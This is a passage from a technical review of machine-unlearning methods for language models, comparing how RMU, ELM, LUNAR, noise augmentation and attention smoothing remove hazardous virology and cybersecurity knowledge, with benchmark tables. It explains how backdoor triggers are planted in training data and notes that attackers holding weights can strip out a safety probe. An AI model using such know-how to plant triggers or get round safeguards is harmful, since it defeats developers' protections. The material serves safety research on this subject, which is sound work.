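Li and colleagues collected two retain sets but used neither in the end. One consisted of general biology papers, excluding the forget papers and anything that matched keywords from the hazardous topics. The other held passages from GitHub on harmless computing subjects such as databases and operating systems. RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues think this is because text close to the forget set teaches the model the removed knowledge again.

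The two losses act at the same time, so "teaches again" may not be quite the right description. The compromise formula suggests that the model hardly loses the knowledge in the first place. A general biology paper shares much of its vocabulary with a hazardous one, and the retain loss holds every shared hidden state where it was. Li and colleagues give no scores for this comparison, but Chen and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, also suggest this, since RMU removed much less knowledge when the retain set came from the same field as the forget set.

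The drawback of using Wikitext is that RMU also damages neighbouring subjects, as already seen on Zephyr-7B. The table adds the two larger models, and each cell shows the MMLU score before and after RMU.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B (%) | Yi-34B (%) | Mixtral-8x7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
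| college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| all 57 subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

On two of the three models, virology scores fell to the level of guessing. If each subject counted equally, the losses in virology and computer security together would lower Zephyr-7B's average by only 0.8 points.

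The damage can also go further than it did in these three models. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports that after RMU, Mistral-7B scored 25.0% in college biology, which is exactly chance, but 58.2% on MMLU overall. Llama-3-8B scored 34.7% and 60.3%. Anyone who edits a model should therefore check the neighbouring subjects one by one.

Gandikota and colleagues report that ELM also reduces accuracy on closely related safe subjects, though less than RMU does, and they list this among its limitations.

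A subject with clearer boundaries is easier to remove. Li and colleagues also built three harmless exercises, in which a model should forget the economics, law or physics questions in MMLU and keep the rest. They chose these subjects partly because each is somewhat separate from the others. Removing physics with RMU greatly lowered scores in college and high-school physics but changed mathematics scores only slightly. Hazardous virology has no clear boundary with the rest of virology, and some of the lost knowledge is useful to people who defend against attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that developers release the edited model to the public and let approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, query the original.

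The choice of retain data also depends on what the model already does well. Llama-3 already declined many harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues included refusals in its retain set for Representation Rerouting. A refusal and a harmful answer follow the same request, so the model may process them similarly at first. If the retain set contained only ordinary conversation, nothing in the training objective would directly protect the refusals, and the edit could replace "I can't help with that" with nonsense. Including refusals trains the model to preserve them while disrupting harmful answers.

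### One forget word in a harmless question

Even a carefully chosen retain set doesn't cover every harmless prompt. In a 2025 paper arguing that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress, Thaker and colleagues found that RMU models often fail on general questions that contain words from the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* applies their test to nine methods.

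This test, like Ling and colleagues' milder one, replaces a wrong MMLU option with a forget word, here the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. In the baking example, a question about the capital of Peru might offer Lima, Cusco, Arequipa and "sourdough". The original Zephyr-7B's accuracy again rose slightly, from 58.4% to 59.8%.

The edited models did not match the original model on retained data. Besides RMU and Adaptive RMU, the table includes RSV, whose target is the original hidden state plus a random vector. The remaining methods train on outputs. DPO trains the model to make "I don't know" more likely than the original answer, and SimNPO is a simpler variant of NPO that corrects for answer length.

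| Method | Retain loss | MMLU (%) | MMLU with a forget word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | – | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | hidden states | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | hidden states | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| RSV | hidden states | 56.6 | 48.8 |
| NPO | squared log-probabilities | 56.2 | 43.2 |
| NPO | KL | 55.8 | 29.4 |
| DPO | squared log-probabilities | 53.5 | 24.9 |
| DPO | KL | 53.7 | 40.8 |
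| SimNPO | squared log-probabilities | 55.9 | 31.2 |
| SimNPO | KL | 55.9 | 33.3 |

The paper reports that accuracy fell, relative to the original model's, by an average of 23.3% for the three representation-level methods, including 19.0% for RMU, and by 43.3% for the six output-level methods. The scores in the table give average losses of about 13 and 26 percentage points, respectively. They also give a relative loss of 20.9% for RMU, rather than 19.0%, so the published rates for the representation-level methods probably come from slightly different runs.

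Representation-level methods did better overall, although NPO with squared log-probabilities did as well as Adaptive RMU. Neither form of the output retain loss was reliably better, since KL did much worse than squared log-probabilities with NPO but much better with DPO.

The virus name is an extreme choice of forget word because it can't appear in the retain set. Wikitext dates from 2016, and the virus was named in 2020. Longer phrases from the forget set did more damage to RMU, whose score fell from 52.7% with two-word phrases to 41.8% with sixteen-word phrases. Among two-word phrases, those closest to the overall meaning of their source document did the most damage.

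Other models were more fragile. With the virus name among the answer options, Llama-3-8B scored 34.4% after RMU and Mistral-7B scored 27.2%. The Mistral model's answer to an anatomy question, for example, would be almost useless if the virus name appeared in the question.

A longer target makes the problem worse. With the loss at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as c rose in RMU, or as the multiplier β rose in Adaptive RMU. Late layers need a larger c, which is another reason to edit an early layer. The advised c, about five times the usual length of the hidden states, is a reasonable starting point for forgetting, but a smaller one is worth trying if the model fails on harmless questions that contain forget words.

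### Forget words as accidental triggers

The paper explains these failures by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone slips altered examples into a model's training data. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase, which makes it respond as the attacker chose.

Unlearning unintentionally sets up the same kind of training. The forget set corresponds to the altered examples, and the fixed vector c·u to the attacker's chosen response. The model learns to produce that vector on forget text, and words typical of such text become the triggers. The retain loss counteracts this by training the model to behave as before on everything else. But Wikitext contains few harmless sentences with forget words, so the model gets little training in distinguishing a hazardous virology paper from an anatomy quiz that mentions a virus.

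This account fits both the results on longer and more typical phrases and the earlier finding that the edited Gemma model builds the added vector from features for infectious disease. However, the paper's mathematics assumes that a forget word shifts the hidden states by random noise centred on zero. A trigger that produces c·u would instead shift them in one consistent direction.

As evidence for the noise assumption, the researchers measured how the forget word changed the hidden states at layer 7. They plotted the changes along the two directions of greatest variation and found a roughly bell-shaped cloud centred near zero. But principal component analysis, the usual method for finding such directions, subtracts the average first. If they used it in the standard way, the cloud would be centred on zero even if every hidden state had moved in the same direction. Measuring the average shift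 along u would be a better check. The average should be near zero if the word adds random noise and clearly positive if it acts as a trigger.

### Adding noise to the retain targets

The proposed remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), blurs the targets of the retain loss so that the model becomes less sensitive to small disturbances. Each time training uses a retain text, it does the following:

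```
run the frozen original model on the retain text up to layer ℓ, giving g
draw δ, with each entry from a normal distribution (mean 0, variance ν)
replace g with g + δ
for RMU:          use g + δ as the target of the retain loss
for NPO and DPO:  run the remaining layers on g + δ and
                  use the resulting output as the target
```

The frozen model has to process the retain text anyway, so the method adds almost no computation. The only new setting is ν, which the researchers chose by trying ten values for each representation-level method and up to fourteen for the others.

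For RMU, it is surprising that this should do anything. Averaged over the noise, the new retain loss is

average of ‖h − (g + δ)‖² = ‖h − g‖² + dν

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state. The last term is a constant, so the best value of h is still g. Suppose g is (2, −1, 0, 1) and two draws of the noise happen to be opposite, giving the targets (2.1, −1.2, 0, 1.1) and (1.9, −0.8, 0, 0.9). Their average is g again. The same averaging explains why a forget target that changes at every step achieves so little.

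Any benefit for RMU must therefore come from the path training takes. Noisy targets make each update noisy, which tends to make training settle where small changes affect the loss less. The paper similarly suggests that RNA smooths the loss. For NPO and DPO, the noise can also change the average target, because it passes through later layers that don't respond symmetrically to opposite disturbances.

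### The theorem can't promise success

The paper also offers a theorem in support of RNA. Let η be the variance of the disturbance that a forget word causes. Let s be the ratio between how sensitive the model's loss is to its hidden states with the forget word present and how sensitive it is without. RNA succeeds, by the paper's definition, if the forget word no longer raises the loss. The theorem puts the probability of success at approximately

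1/2 − (1/π) · arctan( √(η/ν) / (1 + s) )

The arctangent of a positive number lies between 0 and π/2, so this probability cannot exceed one half. The paper acknowledges this limit but introduces the result with the claim that the improvement holds "with high probability".

The proof also contains a slip. It combines two independent sources of noise, whose standard deviations are proportional to 1 and s. Their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is proportional to √(1 + s²), but the proof uses 1 + s. The next table uses s = 1.

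| RNA noise variance ÷ forget-word variance (ν/η) | Probability as published | Probability after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The correction hardly matters when the noise is large, and the limit is still one half, because once RNA's noise is much stronger than the effect of the forget word, the loss is equally likely to rise or fall. The theorem therefore shows that noise can overwhelm the forget word's effect, but this makes the model's answer unpredictable rather than protecting it.

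The theorem's assumptions are also doubtful. It treats the trained model's hidden states as if they contained fresh noise each time the model answers a question, but RNA adds noise only during training, and only to the targets. The theorem also assumes that the noise is small. For RMU on Zephyr-7B, the researchers chose ν = 0.03. If that is a variance, as the paper defines it, the noise vector has a length of √(4,096 × 0.03) ≈ 11, compared with 6.5 for RMU's target. If the program used 0.03 as a standard deviation instead, the length would be about 1.9.

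The theorem also doesn't predict the whole effect of changing ν, so the case for RNA has to rest on its experimental results. According to the formula, more noise should help less and less but never hurt. In the experiments, accuracy on the altered questions rose at first and then declined.

### How much accuracy the noise recovers

The paper measures recovery as the share of the lost accuracy that RNA restores. If the original model scores 60%, the edited model 30% and the edited model with RNA 50%, RNA restores 20 of the 30 lost points, a recovery rate of 67%. On Zephyr-7B, the recovery rate averaged 66.3% for the representation-level methods and 51.7% for the output-level methods.

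| Method | Retain loss | MMLU with a forget word, after RNA (%) | Gain (points) | Published recovery rate (%) | WMDP without → with RNA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | hidden states | 52.3 | 5.0 | 34.2 | 28.2 → 29.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | hidden states | 56.6 | 13.3 | 81.7 | 28.6 → 30.0 |
| RSV | hidden states | 56.4 | 7.6 | 83.2 | 28.4 → 29.6 |
| NPO | squared log-probabilities | 46.3 | 3.1 | 18.5 | 26.2 → 28.8 |
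| NPO | KL | 48.0 | 18.6 | 60.9 | 27.2 → 27.7 |
| DPO | squared log-probabilities | 56.0 | 31.1 | 91.4 | 25.9 → 29.2 |
| DPO | KL | 47.1 | 6.3 | 32.9 | 27.1 → 28.2 |
| SimNPO | squared log-probabilities | 52.5 | 21.3 | 74.2 | 27.1 → 28.7 |
| SimNPO | KL | 41.9 | 8.6 | 32.3 | 26.8 → 27.6 |

Every method improved, and forgetting worsened by at most about three points. Ordinary MMLU scores stayed within a point. But the researchers reported the best of the noise levels they tried, so the results somewhat overstate RNA's benefit. For RMU, which had one of the smallest gains from RNA, two standard ways of making training less brittle produced about half that gain without any such search. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, brought RMU to 49.7%, and dropout, which randomly zeroes some entries during training, brought it to 49.4%. Weight decay also beat RNA on SimNPO with KL, at 45.4%, but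 made several other methods worse.

RMU's gain on Zephyr-7B also disappeared when phrases from the forget set replaced the virus name:

| Length of phrase (words) | RMU (%) | RMU with RNA (%) | DPO, squared log-probabilities (%) | Same DPO with RNA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 27.4 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 48.3 | 47.5 | 26.1 | 55.6 |
| 8 | 44.6 | 42.8 | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| 16 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 32.6 | 52.2 |

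Two other models give RNA better support. Here the forget word is the virus name again.

| Model | Version | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) | MMLU with a forget word (%) | College biology (%) | Computer security (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 31.4 | 60.3 | 34.4 | 34.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU with RNA | 34.6 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 60.4 | 33.0 |
| Mistral-7B | RMU | 31.7 | 58.2 | 27.2 | 25.0 | 33.0 |
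| Mistral-7B | RMU with RNA | 31.7 | 58.6 | 42.2 | 38.1 | 46.0 |

With RNA, Mistral-7B gained 15 points on the questions with a forget word and 13 points in each neighbouring subject, with no change on WMDP. Weaker unlearning therefore doesn't explain why its harmless answers recovered. It may partly explain the recovery on Llama-3-8B, where the WMDP score rose by three points.

In another experiment, RNA clearly did undo the unlearning. The researchers used RMU with c = 150 to remove a set of BBC news articles from a version of Llama-2-7B, and measured word overlap with the correct answers. RMU cut the score from 64.2 to 13.7 on the removed articles, but also from 64.2 to 18.0 on other news. With RNA, the score on other news recovered to as much as 51.0, but the score on the removed articles rose to 53.9. RNA therefore can't fix an edit that is too strong, and helps only when the settings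 already separate forget text from retain text reasonably well.

Models trained with RNA also regained the removed knowledge faster than the others when the researchers trained them further. This may matter more to developers who release a model's weights than to those who keep them private.

If the trigger explanation is right, a more direct remedy might be to add harmless sentences with common forget words to the retain set, though these experiments don't test this. Examples include a news item about a vaccine clinic or, in the baking example, the sum about a baker's loaves. The retain loss would then penalise the model for reacting to the word alone. These sentences should make up only a small part of the set, because RMU fails to remove the knowledge when the retain set shares too much vocabulary with the forget set. A developer could find a suitable proportion by trying several and measuring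 WMDP scores and accuracy on harmless questions with forget words for each.

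## Training the model to stay fluent on the removed subject

RMU's losses don't specify what the model should write about the removed subject. Some researchers accept this. Others train the edited model to write ordinary sentences about the subject, though they disagree about what those sentences should contain.

### Is gibberish a defect?

Zou and colleagues accept incoherent text, describing circuit breaking as sending harmful hidden states towards "incoherent or refusal representations". A harmful answer takes many steps to write, and an attacker has to keep the model producing it through all of them, so disrupting any one step is enough. The best target is then whichever hidden state is least useful for the harmful answer, even if the resulting text is unreadable.

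Users don't have to see the broken text. In one example, Llama-3's hidden states changed sharply in direction and length from layer 10 upwards while the model was processing the opening of a harmful answer, before it had generated any text. Zou and colleagues suggest detecting this change with a probe, a small classifier run on the hidden states. The software could then stop the model and display a message about the harmful request.

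They tested a related idea on the original models, without circuit breaking. A probe checked each token of an answer, and the first token it flagged caused the whole answer to be replaced with a refusal. Averaged over one condition without an attack and four with attacks, the better of two probes cut harmful compliance from 80.6% to 14.3% on Mistral and from 32.6% to 6.8% on Llama-3. Representation Rerouting reached 11.2% and 3.1%, with about the same rate of false alarms. A probe alone gave most of the protection without any gibberish. But the attackers in this test didn't know about the probe, and anyone who has the model's weights can run the model without the probe.

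Gandikota and colleagues want the edited model to write like one that was never trained on the subject. They criticise methods that randomise hidden states for not clearly defining how the edited model should behave. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that gibberish is also a security problem, because it reveals that the model has been edited and an attacker may still be able to extract the information.

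*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents the strictest version of this view. It defines the goal as the predictions of a model trained only on the retained data, and treats refusals, uniform guessing and suppressed answers as substitutes for them. Suppressing an answer can be wrong because the retained data may support it. For example, a model never trained on baking texts might still infer from chemistry that gas makes dough rise, and give that answer a probability of 30%. If an edit holds the probability to 2%, the edited model's predictions differ from the ideal ones by at least 28 percentage points, however well it does on everything else.

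Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LUNAR* that an edited model should say coherently that it can't answer, in words that fit the question. They object both to gibberish and to the made-up answers that a retrained model gives. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a set of invented contracts, leaving out the one to be forgotten. When they asked for that contract's date, the model made one up.

How the model should respond on the removed subject depends mostly on the purpose of the edit. After a request to delete personal data, the natural standard is a model retrained without that data. For hazardous knowledge, few people need the model to imitate ignorance convincingly, and a plain refusal is more useful than incoherent text or an invented fact. Incoherent text is tolerable if a company runs the model itself and can replace the text before anyone reads it, but a developer who releases the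 weights can't rely on that safeguard.

### ELM's target distribution

ELM gets its target from the original model. Gandikota and colleagues run a frozen copy on each forget text three times: once on the text alone, once after a prefix that presents the writer as an expert in the subject, and once after a prefix that presents them as a novice. They treat the two prefixes as labels and compare how well each fits the text.

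Let s be the text so far, x a candidate for the next token, and n and e the novice and expert labels. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the novice label once x has been added:

P(n | s, x) = P(x | n, s) · P(n | s) / P(x | s)

The same formula holds for e. Dividing one by the other cancels P(x | s):

P(n | s, x) / P(e | s, x) = [P(x | n, s) / P(x | e, s)] · [P(n | s) / P(e | s)]

The last bracket is the same for every candidate token, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. ELM multiplies the original probability of each token by the remaining ratio, raised to a power η that sets the strength of the edit:

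target(x) ∝ P(x | s) · [P(x | n, s) / P(x | e, s)]^η

Suppose the text is "Bread dough rises because of the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Next token | Original (%) | After expert prefix (%) | After novice prefix (%) | Novice ÷ expert | Target, η = 1 (%) | Target, η = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yeast | 70 | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 4.6 |
| heat | 20 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 59.3 | 84.8 |
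| oven | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 14.8 | 10.6 |

With η = 1, the products are 35, 80 and 20, and dividing each by their sum of 135 gives the target. "Yeast" drops from first place to second, behind "heat", a plausible mistake. The erase loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the edited model's prediction without any prefix.

ELM's losses compare next-token probabilities and contain no hidden states, so it is not an activation-matching method. The model's hidden states change only because the trainable adapters sit in early layers. Training on output probabilities probably helps fluency, because the gradients pass from the output down through the upper layers and favour changes that those layers can turn into the intended words. RMU's loss does not depend on how the upper layers process the altered hidden states.

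But the strength of the edit may work against fluency. Gandikota and colleagues chose η = 500 after finding that lower values had less effect on both forgetting and general ability. If their program applies the formula exactly as published, a power that large makes the original probabilities almost irrelevant. Suppose a fourth token, "lamp", has an original probability of 0.001% and a ratio of 4.1. It starts out 20,000 times less probable than "heat", but the edit multiplies its probability relative to "heat" by (4.1/4)^500, or about 230,000. In the target, "lamp" is therefore more than eleven times as probable as "heat". A tiny difference between the novice and expert predictions can thus favor a word that makes no sense in the sentence.

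### Learning to continue its own sentences

Gandikota and colleagues found that smaller models trained with the erase loss alone can write incoherently about the removed subject. One likely reason is that the loss uses the forget texts as written, so the model learns what a novice would predict in the middle of an expert's paragraph. When the model answers a question, it has to continue its own text, which soon stops resembling anything in the forget set.

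The fluency loss gives the model practice at this:

```
for each prompt taken from the forget set:
    append a sentence that calls the subject harmful
        and proposes a more enjoyable one
    repeat T times:
        compute the target distribution with the frozen original model
        generate the next token from it and append that token
    run the model under training on the whole text
    compute the loss on the T new tokens only
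```

In the baking example, the prompt might be "What makes sourdough rise?", followed by a suggestion to discuss something more fun. The frozen model might then continue, "My neighbour's parrot has learned to whistle." The loss compares the edited model's predictions with the target distribution only at each word of this continuation. The question and the suggestion serve as context.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the erase, retain and fluency losses. Having the model change the subject is a design choice, and Gandikota and colleagues note that a developer can use a different sentence instead. The chosen sentence evidently influences the finished model. One reply to a hazardous question includes the line "Can somebody give me a different topic instead?" Another contains the phrase "novice writer", which looks like a trace of the novice prefix.

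### How much the fluency loss contributes

Gandikota and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the training on Zephyr-7B. Lower reverse perplexity means more predictable text.

| Training | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| no fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
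| Wikipedia text in the fluency loss | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| random targets in the erase loss | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| no erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 |

When the model is trained without the fluency loss term, reverse perplexity rises, as mentioned earlier, but MMLU drops by less than a point, so someone checking only MMLU would hardly notice the damage.

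Replacing the generated continuations with unrelated Wikipedia text still achieved about 89% of the improvement in reverse perplexity, but the replies were awkward and tended to ignore the prompt. Training on any readable text prevents the worst gibberish, and the generated continuations seem to make the replies somewhat more relevant to the question.

The novice target matters more for forgetting. With random targets in the erase loss, the model kept most of its biology score, but its cybersecurity score still fell nearly to chance. The experiment doesn't explain why the two subjects differ.

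On Llama-3-8B, Gandikota and colleagues varied the weight of the fluency loss:

| Fluency weight | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 61 | 22.3 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 62 | 8.3 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 62 | 7.9 |
| 1.5 | 39 | 62 | 12.0 |
| 2.0 | 35 | 62 | 11.6 |

A weight of 0.5 brings nearly all the improvement and reduces forgetting by six points. Raising it to 1.0 reduces forgetting by three more points for almost no gain, and beyond that the text gets more surprising again. The rise from 7.9 to 12.0 may be partly chance, since reverse perplexity also moved between about 7 and 12.5, without a clear pattern, as the weight of the erase loss changed. The drop from 22.3 is too large to be chance alone, so 0.5 is a sensible starting weight for a model of this size.

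The loss made little difference to two larger models.

| Model | Version | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ELM, no fluency loss | 32.7 | 27.5 | 78.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | original | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
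| Llama-3-70B | ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | ELM, no fluency loss | 32.1 | 28.0 | 75.7 | 4.3 |

Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models distinguish expert from novice text more precisely, so the erase loss disturbs less of the language around the facts. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Larger models also have more layers above the edit, which may help them recover from the disturbance. Whatever the cause, a developer working with a large model can first try training without the fluency loss, which avoids the computation needed to generate continuations.

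Fluent text can still make no sense. Gandikota and colleagues list this among ELM's limitations and suspect that the method changes the probabilities too aggressively, which fits the arithmetic for η = 500. The earlier reply that turned into a page of quotations includes the line "I'm not lazy, I'm on energy save mode", credited to "Unknown, probably". Its sentences are good English but have nothing to do with the question. An automated attack on another hazardous prompt produced a short profile of a Japanese band. Some of this irrelevance is deliberate, since the fluency loss trains the model to continue after a change of subject.

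### Redirecting the model to "I can't answer that"

LUNAR does work on activations. Shen and colleagues rely on the fact that most chat models already decline some questions coherently.

They collect a reference set of prompts that the original model declines. It can consist of harmful requests, or of 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. At one layer, they average the MLP's output over the reference prompts and over the forget prompts, and subtract the second average from the first. Call the result r. If a(x) is the original MLP output for a forget token x, the training target is

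a(x) + r

For retained tokens, the target is the original output a(x). *TULIP* generalizes this to a(x) + c·r, where c controls how far the outputs move.

If the outputs for "dough" and "oven" are (2, −1, 0, 1) and (−1, 2, 1, 0), their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the reference average is (1.5, 0.5, 2.5, −0.5), then r is (1, 0, 2, −1). Adding r to each output gives the targets, (3, −1, 2, 0) for "dough" and (0, 2, 3, −1) for "oven". Their average now equals the reference average, and the difference between them is unchanged. RMU would push both words towards a single point. Preserving the differences between outputs probably explains why LUNAR's refusals can fit the question. When asked for the date of a forgotten contract, the model replied that it couldn't determine the date, and correctly named both companies.

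The MLP's second matrix, the only part that LUNAR trains, is a linear map. With squared distances, training is therefore an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Put the inputs to this matrix, for forget and retained tokens together, in the rows of H, and their target outputs in the rows of A. The best weights are

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ HᵀA

where λ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse stable. Shen and colleagues use gradient descent in practice because inverting such a large matrix is expensive. The formula also implies a limit. If a forget token and a retained token produce nearly the same input, no linear map can shift one output by r and leave the other alone.

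If the reference prompts are harmful requests, the edited model may refuse a question about a contract as unethical. To avoid this, Shen and colleagues choose a layer by scoring each one on how closely its replies resemble an admission of missing information, minus how closely they resemble a warning about harm. They rejected a simpler test, the probability that a reply begins with "I", because raising that probability could make the model write "I" over and over.

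The next table shows their results for Llama-2-7B after unlearning one invented contract. Overlap is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. The last column shows similarity to a set of well-phrased refusals. DPO is the output-level method that favours "I don't know".

| Version | Overlap, forgotten contract (%) | Overlap, retained contracts (%) | Similarity to refusals |
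|---|---|---|---|
| retrained without the contract | 34.1 | 100.0 | 0.355 |
| gradient ascent | 50.7 | 86.6 | 0.353 |
| NPO | 38.0 | 88.2 | 0.352 |
| DPO | 20.0 | 89.0 | 0.524 |
| LUNAR | 0.7 | 92.2 | 0.677 |

LUNAR is clearly the best of these methods at refusing coherently, but whether it is the best at unlearning depends on the standard. Shen and colleagues score each model by its distance from 0% word overlap with the correct answers on forgotten material and 100% on retained material. LUNAR's distance is 7.8 and the retrained model's is 34.1, so a model trained to refuse scores far better than one that never saw the forgotten material. If the goal is to imitate retraining, LUNAR's 0.7% overlap on forgotten material is too low, because wrong guesses about dates and names naturally share some words with the right answers.

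LUNAR narrowly beat DPO on TOFU's invented authors with Llama-2-7B, with a distance of 14.9 against 15.2 (lower is better). Its lead was larger with Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B. LUNAR's refusals on TOFU repeat words from the question, many of which also appear in the correct answers.

LUNAR also removed individual facts that models had learned in pre-training, such as who wrote a famous play. Overlap on the forgotten facts fell to zero for all three models, with either reference set. Overlap on retained facts stayed near 98% for Llama-2 and Qwen2, but was 86% for Gemma. For facts added by fine-tuning, harmful requests worked better as the reference set, because fine-tuned models had become less likely to give "I don't know" answers.

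Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help a model that doesn't already refuse well. They tested it on contracts, authors and single facts, which are much narrower than a field such as virology. A wide forget set shares more of its inputs with harmless text, so the shift is more likely to spread to that text, as the push towards refusal did in Llama-3.

### Blurring attention to lose the facts and keep the grammar

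Attention smoothing is based on the idea that a model needs precise attention to recall a fact, but not to produce a grammatical sentence. An attention layer scores each earlier token for relevance and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Zare Zade and colleagues divide the scores by a temperature τ before the softmax. Setting τ = 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and higher values make them more even.

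| Earlier token | Score | Weight, τ = 1 (%) | Weight, τ = 2.3 (%) | Weight, τ = 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sourdough | 4 | 86.7 | 62.7 | 50.7 |
| rises | 2 | 11.7 | 26.3 | 30.7 |
| the | 0 | 1.6 | 11.0 | 18.6 |

The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with blurred attention in every layer. On forget text, the edited model learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, while an ordinary retain loss preserves the model's behavior on other text. Like ELM, this method trains on outputs, but it uses the teacher instead of ELM's expert and novice prefixes and doesn't require a change of subject.

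To check the idea, Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the factual words in TOFU's answers, such as names and occupations. As τ rose, these words became improbable much faster than grammatical words such as "is" and "the". When they blurred one layer at a time, most of the effect came from layers 3 to 8, and a teacher blurred only in layers 6 to 8 worked almost as well as one blurred everywhere. This agrees with the evidence for editing early layers.

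The temperature can't be set too high, because a model that attends to everything equally can't write coherently. Above τ = 4, the teacher almost always produced gibberish. Zare Zade and colleagues often found that the usable range was between 2 and 3, and they used 2.3 for all the TOFU tests.

They also present a theorem that a range of temperatures exists in which the model forgets facts and stays fluent, but the proof doesn't establish this. It shows that the model forgets above one temperature and stays fluent below another. The two ranges overlap only if the first temperature is no higher than the second. None of the stated assumptions guarantees that, so the case for a usable range rests on the experiments.

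The table compares methods for removing 20 of TOFU's 200 authors from Llama-2-7B. Both scores combine several measures, including word variety, so repetitive text lowers them. The last column describes how each model replied when asked to name an author born in Astana. The correct answer is Nikolai Abilov.

| Method | Usefulness (%) | Forgetting (%) | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | 54.4 | 11.2 | the word "running", repeated |
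| NPO | 57.0 | 70.4 | a rambling biography of someone else |
| DPO | 0.0 | 74.4 | not sure about the topic |
| training towards uniform guessing | 73.8 | 44.3 | "Nikolai Abkov" |
| refusals, with retained answers protected | 74.2 | 61.3 | not acquainted with the topic |
| attention smoothing | 73.3 | 78.2 | "Yevgeny Grinch" |

DPO scores zero for usefulness because it made the model refuse questions about the retained authors too. Attention smoothing has the best balance. Its sample answer is a fluent sentence with an invented name, which is roughly what a model retrained without the forget set would produce. The smoothed model's answers on the forget set still overlapped with the correct ones by 34.6%, but that isn't necessarily a failure, since the retrained Llama-2-7B of Shen and colleagues scored 31.7% on a similar measure with a smaller TOFU forget set.

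A developer who prefers refusals can combine a refusal method with attention smoothing. When Zare Zade and colleagues added attention smoothing to the refusal method in the table, usefulness rose to 75.6% and forgetting rose to 86.8%. They report that the model could still refuse.

Results outside TOFU are more mixed. On a set of news articles, attention smoothing reduced word-for-word recall from 57.9 to 8.8, well below a retrained model's 20.2, but the score for knowledge of the articles fell only from 64.4 to 46.8, compared with 32.8 after retraining. Removing knowledge of real people from Llama-3-8B lowered MMLU by about one point, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.5% to 68.8%, or to 63.9% with a different retain loss. Smoothing attention may interfere with multi-step arithmetic, so developers should test arithmetic separately.

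For hazardous knowledge, Zare Zade and colleagues applied the idea to hidden states. Their method uses RMU's retain loss and trains the same three MLPs, but the target for each forget token is the blurred teacher's layer 7 hidden state for that token.

| Model | Version | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | attention smoothing | 32.1 | 31.7 | 57.5 |
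| Mistral-7B-Instruct | original | 65.1 | 41.5 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | RMU | 30.7 | 32.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | attention smoothing | 31.5 | 29.5 | 57.2 |

The two methods are about equally effective at making the model forget. In principle, the blurred target should disrupt the upper layers much less than a random vector does, because it differs from token to token and comes from a model that can still write sentences. But these results are all multiple-choice scores. Having both edited models answer the WMDP questions in free text would show whether the blurred target also produces better text.

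## Measuring whether the output has degenerated

Multiple-choice scores can't show whether attention smoothing produces better text than RMU. MT-Bench can't either, because its conversations don't cover the removed subject. On Zephyr-7B, RMU hardly changed the MT-Bench score but roughly quadrupled reverse perplexity.

Testing fluency requires scoring the model's answers about the removed subject. Researchers mostly measure the perplexity of the text, count repeated phrases or ask another language model to rate it. Repetition and incoherent text can have opposite effects on these scores, so relying on only one can miss degenerated output.

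### Perplexity and reverse perplexity

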